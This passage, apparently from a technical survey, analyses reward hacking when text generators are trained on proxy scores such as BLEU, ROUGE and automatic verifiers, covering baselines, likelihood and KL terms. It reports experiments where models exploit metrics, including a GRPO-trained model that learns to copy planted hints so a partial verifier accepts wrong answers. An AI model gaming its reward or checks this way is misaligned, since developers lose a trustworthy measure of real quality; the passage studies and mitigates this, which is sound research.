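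A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, so this gain cannot come from any preference for better translations. Choshen and colleagues suspect that the model's probabilities became more concentrated. Most sampled tokens already had a high probability, and a positive reward raises the probability of each sampled token further. After training on the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning that the probability was spread over fewer tokens.

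They also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, using starting probabilities from a real translation model. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second place. When the real model did not rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time.

Subtracting a baseline tests their explanation. With a constant reward of 1 and a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the model does not update. If concentration also caused the gains under the BLEU reward, subtracting a baseline should remove much of the benefit. Choshen and colleagues report that doing so stopped their model from learning.

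Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got the opposite result. They trained on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, starting from either a model already trained on this data or one first trained on other text. The BLEU scores below come from beam search with five candidates. The last column shows how much the average probability of the most likely token increased in the model first trained on other text.

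| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new data | Increase in top probability, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
| BLEU reward minus the running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

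On the new data, the constant reward concentrated the probabilities most but did not improve BLEU. At a tenth of the learning rate, it raised BLEU by 0.09 on average. Subtracting the average reward from the BLEU reward raised the score by 1.9 points compared with the plain BLEU reward, which would be hard to explain if the reward were irrelevant.

The two papers are easier to reconcile when the model is trained on data it already knows. Choshen and colleagues trained on such data, and when Kiegeland and Kreutzer did the same, every method gained less than 0.6 BLEU. When there is little left to learn from the reward, a small side effect can account for most of the change. Concentration may therefore explain the gain Choshen and colleagues found without explaining gains in general.

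Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that the average-reward baseline helped move correct tokens up from the lowest ranks. The plain BLEU reward is never negative, so it can only reinforce what the model samples. With a baseline, training can also shift probability away from a poor sample and towards tokens the model has not sampled. An exploit that starts at a low rank could rise in the same way. Both papers measured BLEU, which was also the basis of the training score, so their results don't show whether the translations improved.

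Minimum risk training did best on both datasets, although Choshen and colleagues prove that it doesn't maximise the expected score. Their counterexample is a policy with one parameter and three outputs. The expected score is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but minimum risk training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected score only slightly, from 0.5625 to about 0.5605. As with the critic's estimates, the method's optimum differs from the proxy's for reasons unrelated to quality.

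### Hacking without noise

If gradient noise caused reward hacking, exact gradients would prevent it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested this on problems small enough to compute the exact gradient over all possible responses. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) means training on an automatic check. Their verifier accepted every correct response and some wrong ones, and they varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start of training.

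When wrong responses initially made up half of the accepted ones, correctness fell throughout training as acceptance rose. When they initially made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, as quality does in the three-output example. At 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout training. The noise was zero in all three cases, so the starting policy caused the difference.

The wrong responses did not need a higher score to take over. Moya and colleagues show that their share of the accepted responses grows exactly when

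$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G) \cdot (\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

Here $G$, $H$ and $N$ are the correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, $\bar s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of each group, and $q$ is the wrong responses' share of those accepted. The condition does not include a baseline. Its last term is never negative and grows with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. The other term is positive when a change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also makes wrongly accepted responses more likely relative to correct ones.

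They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO and sampled updates. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, which gave a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before GRPO, supervised training had taught the model to solve the problem, to copy the hint and to give answers that the verifier would reject.

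| | Before GRPO | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong responses among those accepted | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The pattern was the same with all five random seeds, after only 320 sampled responses per run. A different mix of supervised examples gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. GRPO's group-mean baseline did not prevent this, and it could not have favoured correct answers over copied hints, because both had the same score.

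The rule $p_i(r_i - V)$ explains part of the shift. If each group of responses counts as a single output, the copied hints start with a probability of 0.39 and the correct answers with 0.305. At equal scores, the logit of the more probable group grows faster. In this simple model, correctness would first rise to about 36.5%, because both groups gain probability from the rejected answers. Once few rejected answers remain, the copied hints gain probability from the correct answers, but correctness would still be about 28% when acceptance reached 99.4%. The rest of the fall to 2.2% probably involves the parameters the responses share. Copying is the same simple operation on every prompt, so it may be easy to reinforce across prompts.

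Moya and colleagues built the task to contain a hack and taught the model to use it, so the speed of the collapse is weak evidence about ordinary training. They also did not compare baselines. However, they prove a more general result that no method using only the prompts, responses, verifier scores and model internals can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking the correct ones. This is because the same data could always have come from a case where different accepted responses were correct. The result applies to any baseline computed from the scores. It only rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible case, so a method could still work on a particular task if the developer knew something about the likely errors.

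Adding information about correctness changed the result. In a variant of the experiment, Moya and colleagues checked accepted responses for correctness and used these audits to estimate the direction in which wrong responses become more probable. They removed the part of this direction that would change the acceptance rate and subtracted the rest from each update. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Partial audits were probably more effective here than they would be against many different exploits, because the wrong responses were all of one kind.

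### Comparing baselines by more than the training score

Few experiments change only the baseline, and those that do mostly report the metric used in training. Luo's comparison of the greedy baseline with the average of the other samples comes closest to a useful test, because he also reported metrics not used in training.

| Metric | Five-run average: greedy | Five-run average: other samples | Transformer: greedy | Transformer: other samples |
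|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (trained) | 127.3 | 127.9 | 126.6 | 129.6 |
| BLEU-4 | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| METEOR | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| SPICE | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 22.8 |

None of the other metrics fell, so there is no sign that the less noisy baseline made hacking worse. They hardly moved across five runs, and they all rose on the transformer, though that comparison has only one run per baseline. All these metrics compare captions with the same human references, and SPICE barely penalises bad grammar, so they could all miss the same flaw. Luo had no human ratings to check for one.

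Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured only BLEU. The mathematics experiments by Zeng and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues used a score so close to the goal that the experiments could show little about a gap between the two. So none of these comparisons shows whether a better baseline changes how much real quality comes with a given proxy score.

A direct test would be to train the same starting model on the same flawed proxy with several baselines and measure quality at every checkpoint. Checkpoints should be compared at equal proxy scores, because after the same number of updates the less noisy run will usually have optimised the proxy further. If the baseline affects only speed, the plots of quality against proxy score should nearly coincide. A run that divides by the standard deviation might follow a different curve, because it gives prompts different weights. The digit-replacement task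 would suit this test, because a program can check every answer fully.

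## Does adding a likelihood or reference term narrow the gap?

Unlike a baseline, a likelihood term or a KL penalty changes the training objective. The likelihood term pulls the policy towards human-written references, and the KL penalty pulls it towards the outputs of an earlier model. People seldom end a caption with "with a", so this pull should discourage exploits of that kind. Whether it does depends on its strength, and the training score is a poor guide to the right strength.

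Developers add the likelihood or reference term in different ways. Some start training with maximum likelihood and gradually switch to the score. Others train on a weighted sum of both losses throughout. Others use a KL penalty, which doesn't need reference texts and instead penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed model.

### A schedule from likelihood to reward

MIXER, a method from Ranzato and colleagues, first trains the model with maximum likelihood for several epochs. It then applies the score to the last two or three words of each output, and adds another two or three every few epochs until the score covers the whole output.

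The gradual schedule narrows the search that REINFORCE has to do. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives each word about the same probability, while a good likelihood-trained model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 50 words. When Ranzato and colleagues started REINFORCE from a random network, it did not converge in a reasonable time. Mixing the likelihood and REINFORCE losses without the gradual schedule also failed from a random start.

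By the end of the schedule, the likelihood term has no weight. The last phase optimises the same expected score as an ordinary policy gradient, so its optimum has the same exploits. On generating headlines from the first sentence of a news story, the results depended on the metric used as the score.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, trained on ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
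| MIXER, trained on BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on BLEU raised both metrics, whereas training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 by a quarter and lowered BLEU by more than a quarter. Length may explain part of this difference, because the ROUGE-2 used here measured only recall and, unlike BLEU, did not penalise extra words. The comparison included no human ratings of the headlines. In one published example, a story about Greece risking bankruptcy "if it does not take radical extra measures" was given a MIXER headline that began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

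Most later systems use a shorter version of this schedule, training on likelihood first and then on the score. Captioning models trained this way still learned to end captions with "with a".

### Keeping both losses in summarisation

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, kept the likelihood loss until the end of training. They expected ROUGE to reward unreadable text, and they reasoned that a likelihood-trained model is a language model, which captures readability better than word overlap does. Their loss was

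$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}.$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy-gradient loss with the greedy baseline from self-critical training, and the score was ROUGE-L. When the score was ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The main dataset had 287,113 training pairs of articles and summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Paulus and colleagues first trained a recurrent network with maximum likelihood, then used it as the starting point for one model trained on ROUGE-L alone and another trained on the mixture. Crowd workers read 100 articles, each with the human summary and the models' summaries, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

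| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reward-only training produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. The mixture kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain and less than half of the ROUGE-L gain, and people rated its summaries best on both scales. Its lead over likelihood-only training in these ratings is about 0.3 points, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error, so that lead could be partly chance. The reward-only model's loss of 2.6 points in readability is too large to attribute to chance.

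The damage was mostly short, broken sentences near the end of the summaries. One reward-only summary of a Formula One report finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and had a ROUGE-1 of 50.00. The likelihood-only summary of the same report scored 41.58, and the mixture's scored 44.00. During testing, the decoder was prevented from writing any three-word sequence twice in a summary, which would have hidden from the raters any tendency to repeat phrases.

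The likelihood term restored fluency more than accuracy. The mixture's summary of the same race report is in complete sentences, but one of them describes the driver Jenson Button as somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". According to the article, Nico Rosberg beat his team-mate Lewis Hamilton only once in 11 races.

On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, the mixture kept nearly all of the ROUGE-1 gain from reward-only training. The scores were 44.26 for likelihood, 47.22 for reward only, and 47.03 for the mixture. Paulus and colleagues collected no human ratings on this dataset, so a developer who saw only these scores would have had no reason to prefer the mixture over reward-only training.

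### What a weight of 0.9984 means

Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which leaves a weight of 0.0016 for likelihood. The likelihood term can still matter at this weight because the two losses are on very different scales. ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 for a whole summary, while the likelihood loss sums $-\log$ probabilities over every token of the reference and can easily reach 100 nats or more.

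The policy-gradient term raises the expected score $J$, so training on the mixture amounts to maximising

$$J(\theta) - \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, L_{\text{ML}}(\theta),$$

and the fraction is 0.0016. Each extra nat of likelihood loss per summary therefore cancels 0.0016 of ROUGE-L, or 0.16 points on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

Reward-only training gained 3.59 points of ROUGE-L over likelihood training. Under the mixed loss, this gain would offset an increase of at most $0.0359/0.0016$, or about 22 nats, in the negative log-likelihood of each reference. The summaries averaged 53 tokens, so the limit is 0.42 nats per token. If the change in the policy lowered the geometric mean probability of the reference tokens by a factor of more than about 1.5, the mixed loss would rise despite the ROUGE gain. A policy that drifts towards fragments could easily exceed that limit.

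The calculation assumes that the code followed the formulas, with ROUGE between 0 and 1 and a likelihood loss summed over tokens. The human ratings support it without that assumption, because the two models differ only in the likelihood term and their readability ratings are 2.86 points apart.

### The same mixture in translation

A mixed loss does not guarantee that a higher score brings better text. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained their translation models with likelihood until they stopped improving, and then refined them with

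$$\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(\hat y, y)\right], \qquad \alpha = 0.017,$$

where $y$ is the human translation. Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, the score $r$ was a substitute that they called GLEU (unrelated to the grammar-correction metric of the same name). It counts matching sequences of one to four tokens, computes their precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The baseline was the mean score of 15 sampled translations.

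On English–French, the refinement raised average BLEU across eight models from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, it raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data but lowered test BLEU from 24.67 to 24.60.

Google then combined eight English–French models of each kind and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
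|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined with the mixture | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating did not rise. Wu, Schuster and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what the raters valued. From the phrase-based system to the first neural one (first row), the human rating rose by 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would have added roughly 0.14 points. But those two systems differ in far more than their BLEU, so the true expected gain could be smaller. Because of this doubt, Google left the refinement out of its experiments on production data.

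Changing the decoder also achieved some of the BLEU gain without any training on the score. With plain beam search, the refined model beat the likelihood model on the development data by 1.7 BLEU (32.0 against 30.3). Adjusting the decoder to correct for length and cover the whole source sentence raised the refined model to 32.2 and the likelihood model to 31.4, cutting the difference by about half. The refinement had apparently taught the model not to leave out parts of the source, which the decoder changes also helped prevent.

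Google did not rate a model trained on the score alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the likelihood term prevented damage. The experiment does show that a model trained on a mixed loss can stay fluent and raise the metric without readers liking its output more.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the likelihood weight on three language pairs. They weighted likelihood by $\alpha$ and the reward by $1-\alpha$, and tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. The table shows BLEU on the test sets, averaged over at least five runs.

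| Language pair | Likelihood only | Reward only | Mixture, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.02 | 27.23 | 27.48 |
| English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.47 | 34.63 |
| Chinese–English | 24.29 | 24.72 | 25.04 |

A weight of 0.3 worked best, and higher weights brought no further gain. Here the likelihood term raised the proxy itself, whereas in summarisation it lowered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and raised the human ratings. Wu, Tian and colleagues credit the term with making training more stable, which helps optimisation. Their results are all in BLEU, so they don't show whether the extra points made the output better for readers.

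Much of the wide variation in these papers' weights comes from the scale of the score. Wu, Tian and colleagues multiplied BLEU by the length of the reference, so their reward could reach 25 for a 25-token reference. The table puts each metric on a scale from 0 to 100 and shows how large a gain outweighs one extra nat of likelihood loss under each paper's weight.

| Experiment | Weight as published | Gain that outweighs one nat |
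|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | 0.9984 on the reward | 0.16 points of ROUGE-L |
| Google | 0.017 on likelihood | 1.7 points of GLEU |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | 0.3 on likelihood | 1.7 points of BLEU (25-token reference) |

The two translation experiments ended up with nearly the same trade-off. In both, likelihood counted for about ten times as much as in the summarisation experiment. Before copying a weight from a paper, a developer should check the range of the score and whether the code sums or averages the likelihood loss over tokens.

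### When the mixture fails

In *Answers Unite!*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) used a mixed loss for every model they trained on a score, and one model's summaries still became nearly unreadable. They used the same CNN and *Daily Mail* articles but a different recurrent network. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

One model was trained on ROUGE-L alone, and others on the sum of ROUGE-L and two question-answering measures. For these measures, software turns facts from the article into questions, and a question-answering model tries to answer them using only the summary. One measure is a score for how correct the answers are, and the other is the probability the model gives the right answer.

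| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Mixture with ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Mixture with the sum, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Mixture with the sum, weights fitted to human ratings | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human summary | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

With ROUGE-L as the score, readability fell by almost five points, a larger drop than in Paulus and colleagues' reward-only run. The summaries often began sensibly and then turned into meaningless text. With the fitted sum as the score, readability stayed about the same and relevance rose.

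The experiment doesn't quite show that the choice of score matters more than the likelihood term, because the likelihood weight may have differed between runs as well. Scialom and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ for the two sums but don't give the value for the ROUGE-L run. If they took 0.9984 from Paulus and colleagues, a weight that had kept one network's output readable failed to do so for another.

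In Scialom and colleagues' formula, as in the earlier one, $\gamma$ multiplies the reward loss. Lowering it from 0.9984 to 0.5 therefore makes likelihood count 624 times as much relative to the reward, if the reward keeps the same scale. They tried both values with the new scores and got better results with 0.5, so the good summaries seem to have come from a better score and a stronger likelihood term together. Puzzlingly, they argue that $\gamma = 0.5$ shows that a better score removes the need for likelihood to keep summaries readable.

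Their analysis of the earlier human ratings does support the reasoning behind mixed losses. Across the summaries Paulus and colleagues had collected, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. The probability that BERT, a pretrained language model, assigned to a summary correlated more strongly with readability (0.21) but less with relevance (0.08). A language model and a word-overlap metric therefore capture partly different aspects of quality, although both correlate only weakly with the ratings.

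### What the likelihood term restrains

The likelihood loss depends only on the probability the policy assigns to the references, not on the policy's own outputs. An exploit therefore raises this loss only indirectly, by lowering the probability of the references.

The three outputs from the discussion of baselines make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that human references for the input are A (the good output) 60% of the time and B (the mediocre one) 40% of the time, and never C (the exploit). With a likelihood weight of $\lambda$ relative to the score, training maximises

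$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \lambda \sum_i q_i \log p_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of references that are output $i$. At the optimum, $r_i + \lambda q_i / p_i$ has the same value $\mu$ for every output with a positive probability. For C, which has no references, that value is simply its score, 0.9. Solving the other two equations gives $p_A = 0.6\lambda/(0.9-0.6) = 2\lambda$ and $p_B = 0.4\lambda/(0.9-0.5) = \lambda$. C gets whatever is left, $1 - 3\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ reaches one third, nothing is left and C disappears.

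| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Proxy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A strong enough likelihood term removes the exploit completely, but also keeps B at about its share of the references. The policy ends up only slightly better than the human data, whose average quality is 0.74. With a weaker term, C takes over quickly while the proxy keeps rising, so a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on the proxy will set it too low.

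In a real network, the likelihood term restrains some exploits better than others. It evaluates the policy only after correct prefixes, because the references supply the preceding words. This weakness was the original motivation for training on whole outputs. A captioning model that writes "with a" where a human caption would stop assigns less probability to the reference's end marker, which directly raises the loss. But when a model starts well and then drifts into fragments, it is continuing from prefixes that no reference contains, and the likelihood loss does little to constrain what it writes there. This could be why the summaries of Scialom and colleagues degraded towards the end.

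Mixed losses have also worked with a learned metric, at least as measured by other metrics. Yan and colleagues avoided the collapse onto a hotel review by mixing BLEURT with likelihood.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty does look at the policy's own outputs, including the strange ones. It subtracts a cost from the expected score:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

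where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before training on the score. In practice, training can subtract $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the score of each sampled output. An output that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference model pays $2.3\beta$.

The best policy for this objective is the one from which Beigi and colleagues reconstructed rewards:

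$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best, solve this for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. The reference model cancels, which leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. $\pi^*$ reweights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$.

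The table applies this to A, B and C, with the starting policy as the reference model. The last column gives the distance from the starting policy in nats.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Proxy | Quality | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
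| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 3.60 |

Weakening the penalty $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 hardly changes anything, but going from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the policy collapse. The highest quality that any $\beta$ can reach here is about 0.753, less than 0.02 above the starting policy.

The sudden change comes from the exponential. The ratio of C's probability to A's is

$$\frac{\pi^*(C)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\, e^{(r_C - r_A)/\beta} = \frac{1}{60}\, e^{0.3/\beta},$$

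which passes 1 when $\beta$ drops below $0.3/\log 60$, or 0.073. If the reference model wrote C a hundred times less often, the threshold would only fall to 0.034. A rare exploit is therefore somewhat safer than a common one, but a modest increase in its lead on the metric can undo the difference. The threshold also scales with the score, so a $\beta$ that is safe for BLEU between 0 and 1 is a hundred times too small for BLEU between 0 and 100.

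The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the proxy still determines the direction. A policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 is slightly closer to the starting point (0.47 nats) than the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ and has much higher quality (0.83 against 0.67). But its proxy score is lower (0.62 against 0.65), and the penalised optimum always has the highest proxy score possible at its distance from the starting point.

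Training without a penalty passes through policies much like this one before C dominates. In this example, stopping such a run at the right moment would work better than any KL penalty. The penalty's advantage is that nobody has to find that moment. At $\beta = 0.2$ the policy settles at a quality of 0.75, while without a penalty it ends near 0.1.

The formula also helps explain why KL penalties did not stop the translation models of Pang and colleagues from filling their output with ellipses, or the policies of Liu, Yu and colleagues from exploiting their judges. An exploit survives whenever its proxy-score lead over ordinary output, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was than that output in the reference model. The penalty is therefore small for a trick that the reference model already uses occasionally.

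### Errors with heavy tails

The KL optimum exists only if $Z(x)$, the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is finite. If large errors in the proxy become rare only slowly, $Z(x)$ may be infinite, and then no value of $\beta$ limits how high the proxy score can go.

Suppose that the proxy equals the true quality plus an error, and that the error exceeds $t$ in a fraction $1/t^2$ of the reference model's outputs. Let a policy write outputs with an error above $t$ 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its distance from that model is

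$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{1/t^2} + 0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{1 - 1/t^2}.$$

For $t = 10{,}000$, the KL distance is 0.13 nats and the policy's average error is at least 100. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the distance is only 0.22 nats and the average error is at least 10,000. The proxy can thus grow without limit with very little KL. If these outputs are no better than any others, quality doesn't improve.

If the errors are normally distributed instead, the penalty soon stops the policy from exploiting them. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. Writing such outputs 1% of the time adds 0.48 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raises the average error by only about 0.1. Each further increase in the average error requires more added divergence than the one before.

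BLEU and ROUGE have a maximum, so they cannot have an infinite tail, and a developer can clip any other score to give it a maximum too. A learned metric or reward model with a linear output layer has no built-in maximum. A real model with a length limit can write only finitely many outputs, so an optimum always exists, but the same arithmetic applies over whatever range the errors stay heavy-tailed. Before relying on a KL penalty, a developer can score a large sample from the reference model and check whether a few outputs score far above all the others.

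### A guarantee for the supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a likelihood term limits reward hacking when the reward is learned from human comparisons. The paper traces reward hacking to gaps in the data. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well but score responses differently when those responses are unlike any in the data. An ordinary method picks one of these functions, and the policy then shifts toward responses that this function scores too highly.

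Their method picks the reward function pessimistically. It looks for the policy that does best against an adversary:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_{\text{data}}(r) \right\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a baseline distribution, such as the responses that people preferred. The adversary chooses $r$ to keep the loss $L_{\text{data}}$ on the human comparisons low while also giving the policy a low reward relative to the baseline. It therefore has to follow the comparisons where they determine the reward, but elsewhere it lowers the policy's reward.

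This looks hard to compute, but under some conditions the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. The best policy for a given $r$ is then the KL optimum from above, and inserting it leaves a single loss for the policy:

$$L(\theta) = \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\right] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta).$$

The first term is what the adversary has become, an ordinary supervised maximum-likelihood loss on the baseline responses. The second term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

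A small example from the paper shows why DPO needs the extra term. There are three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has a probability of zero, whatever the split between $a$ and $c$, so a policy that writes the worthless $c$ half the time is optimal. With the supervised loss $-\log \pi(a)$ added, the only optimal policy is to always write $a$. DPO already has a KL penalty, but Liu, Lu and colleagues point out that its strength $\beta$ changes only how much each comparison counts. The supervised loss changes the direction of the update.

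The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy's true expected reward falls short of that of $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]}{4\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\iota$ grows slowly with the variety of reward functions that the method considers. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, provided that $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink at that rate too.

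The proof assumes that people's choices follow the logistic preference model, that the true reward is in the method's set of reward functions, and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The data must also cover the policy $\pi$ well enough for $C_\pi$ to be finite. This coefficient measures how badly a reward function can misjudge $\pi$, relative to the baseline responses, while staying close to the true reward on the comparisons. The data need not cover bad responses, which makes the result useful because nobody can collect examples of every exploit. The step from the adversary to the supervised loss also requires the set of reward functions to be compact and close to convex.

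The bound depends heavily on the range of the reward. If we set $C_\pi = 1$ and $\iota = 1$ and ignore the KL term, the guaranteed shortfall becomes smaller than the whole range of the reward after about 300 comparisons when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but only after about 30 million when they lie between 0 and 5. The theorem supports the form of the loss, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data is enough. Liu, Lu and colleagues also report that their loss did better than DPO on two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models, including on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

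None of this carries over to a fixed metric such as BLEU. The proof treats the proxy's errors as uncertainty that more comparisons would remove, and the adversary can lower the policy's reward only because other reward functions also fit the data. BLEU is known exactly, but it is not the true reward, and more training data would not bring it closer. A learned metric is closer to the theorem's setting while its developers are still collecting ratings, but once they freeze it and train a policy on it, it is as fixed as BLEU. The case for a likelihood term then rests on the experiments. In those above, the human ratings are all of outputs from recurrent networks built between 2016 and 2019, which were far less fluent to begin with than large pretrained models are.

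## Combining scores and repairing the metric

A likelihood term or a KL penalty keeps the policy close to existing text but does not fix the faults in the score. Developers can also change the score itself, most simply by adding another score to it. The added score blocks an exploit only if it penalises that exploit by more than the exploit gains on the original score.

### How much weight a second score needs

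In the earlier examples, output A is good, B is mediocre and C is an exploit. Their proxy scores $r$ are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and their quality is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose a second score $s$ is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for these outputs, and the developer trains on $(1-w)\,r + w\,s$.

| Weight $w$ | A | B | C | Best output | Its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.900 | C | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.660 | 0.560 | 0.690 | C | 0.1 |
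| 0.35 | 0.670 | 0.570 | 0.655 | A | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.550 | A | 0.9 |

If training fully optimises the sum, lowering the weight from 0.35 to 0.30 brings the exploit back and cuts quality from 0.9 to 0.1. The switch happens at a weight of one third, where

$$(1-w)(r_C - r_A) = w\,(s_A - s_C).$$

If an exploit beat A on both scores, no weighting of the two would remove it. Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse onto a hotel review by combining metrics in pairs, which worked because only BLEURT overrated the review.

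Computing the threshold requires the exploit's scores, so a developer can't do it before seeing the exploit. A weight that blocks one exploit may also be too low for the next.

### Closing the holes in a translation metric

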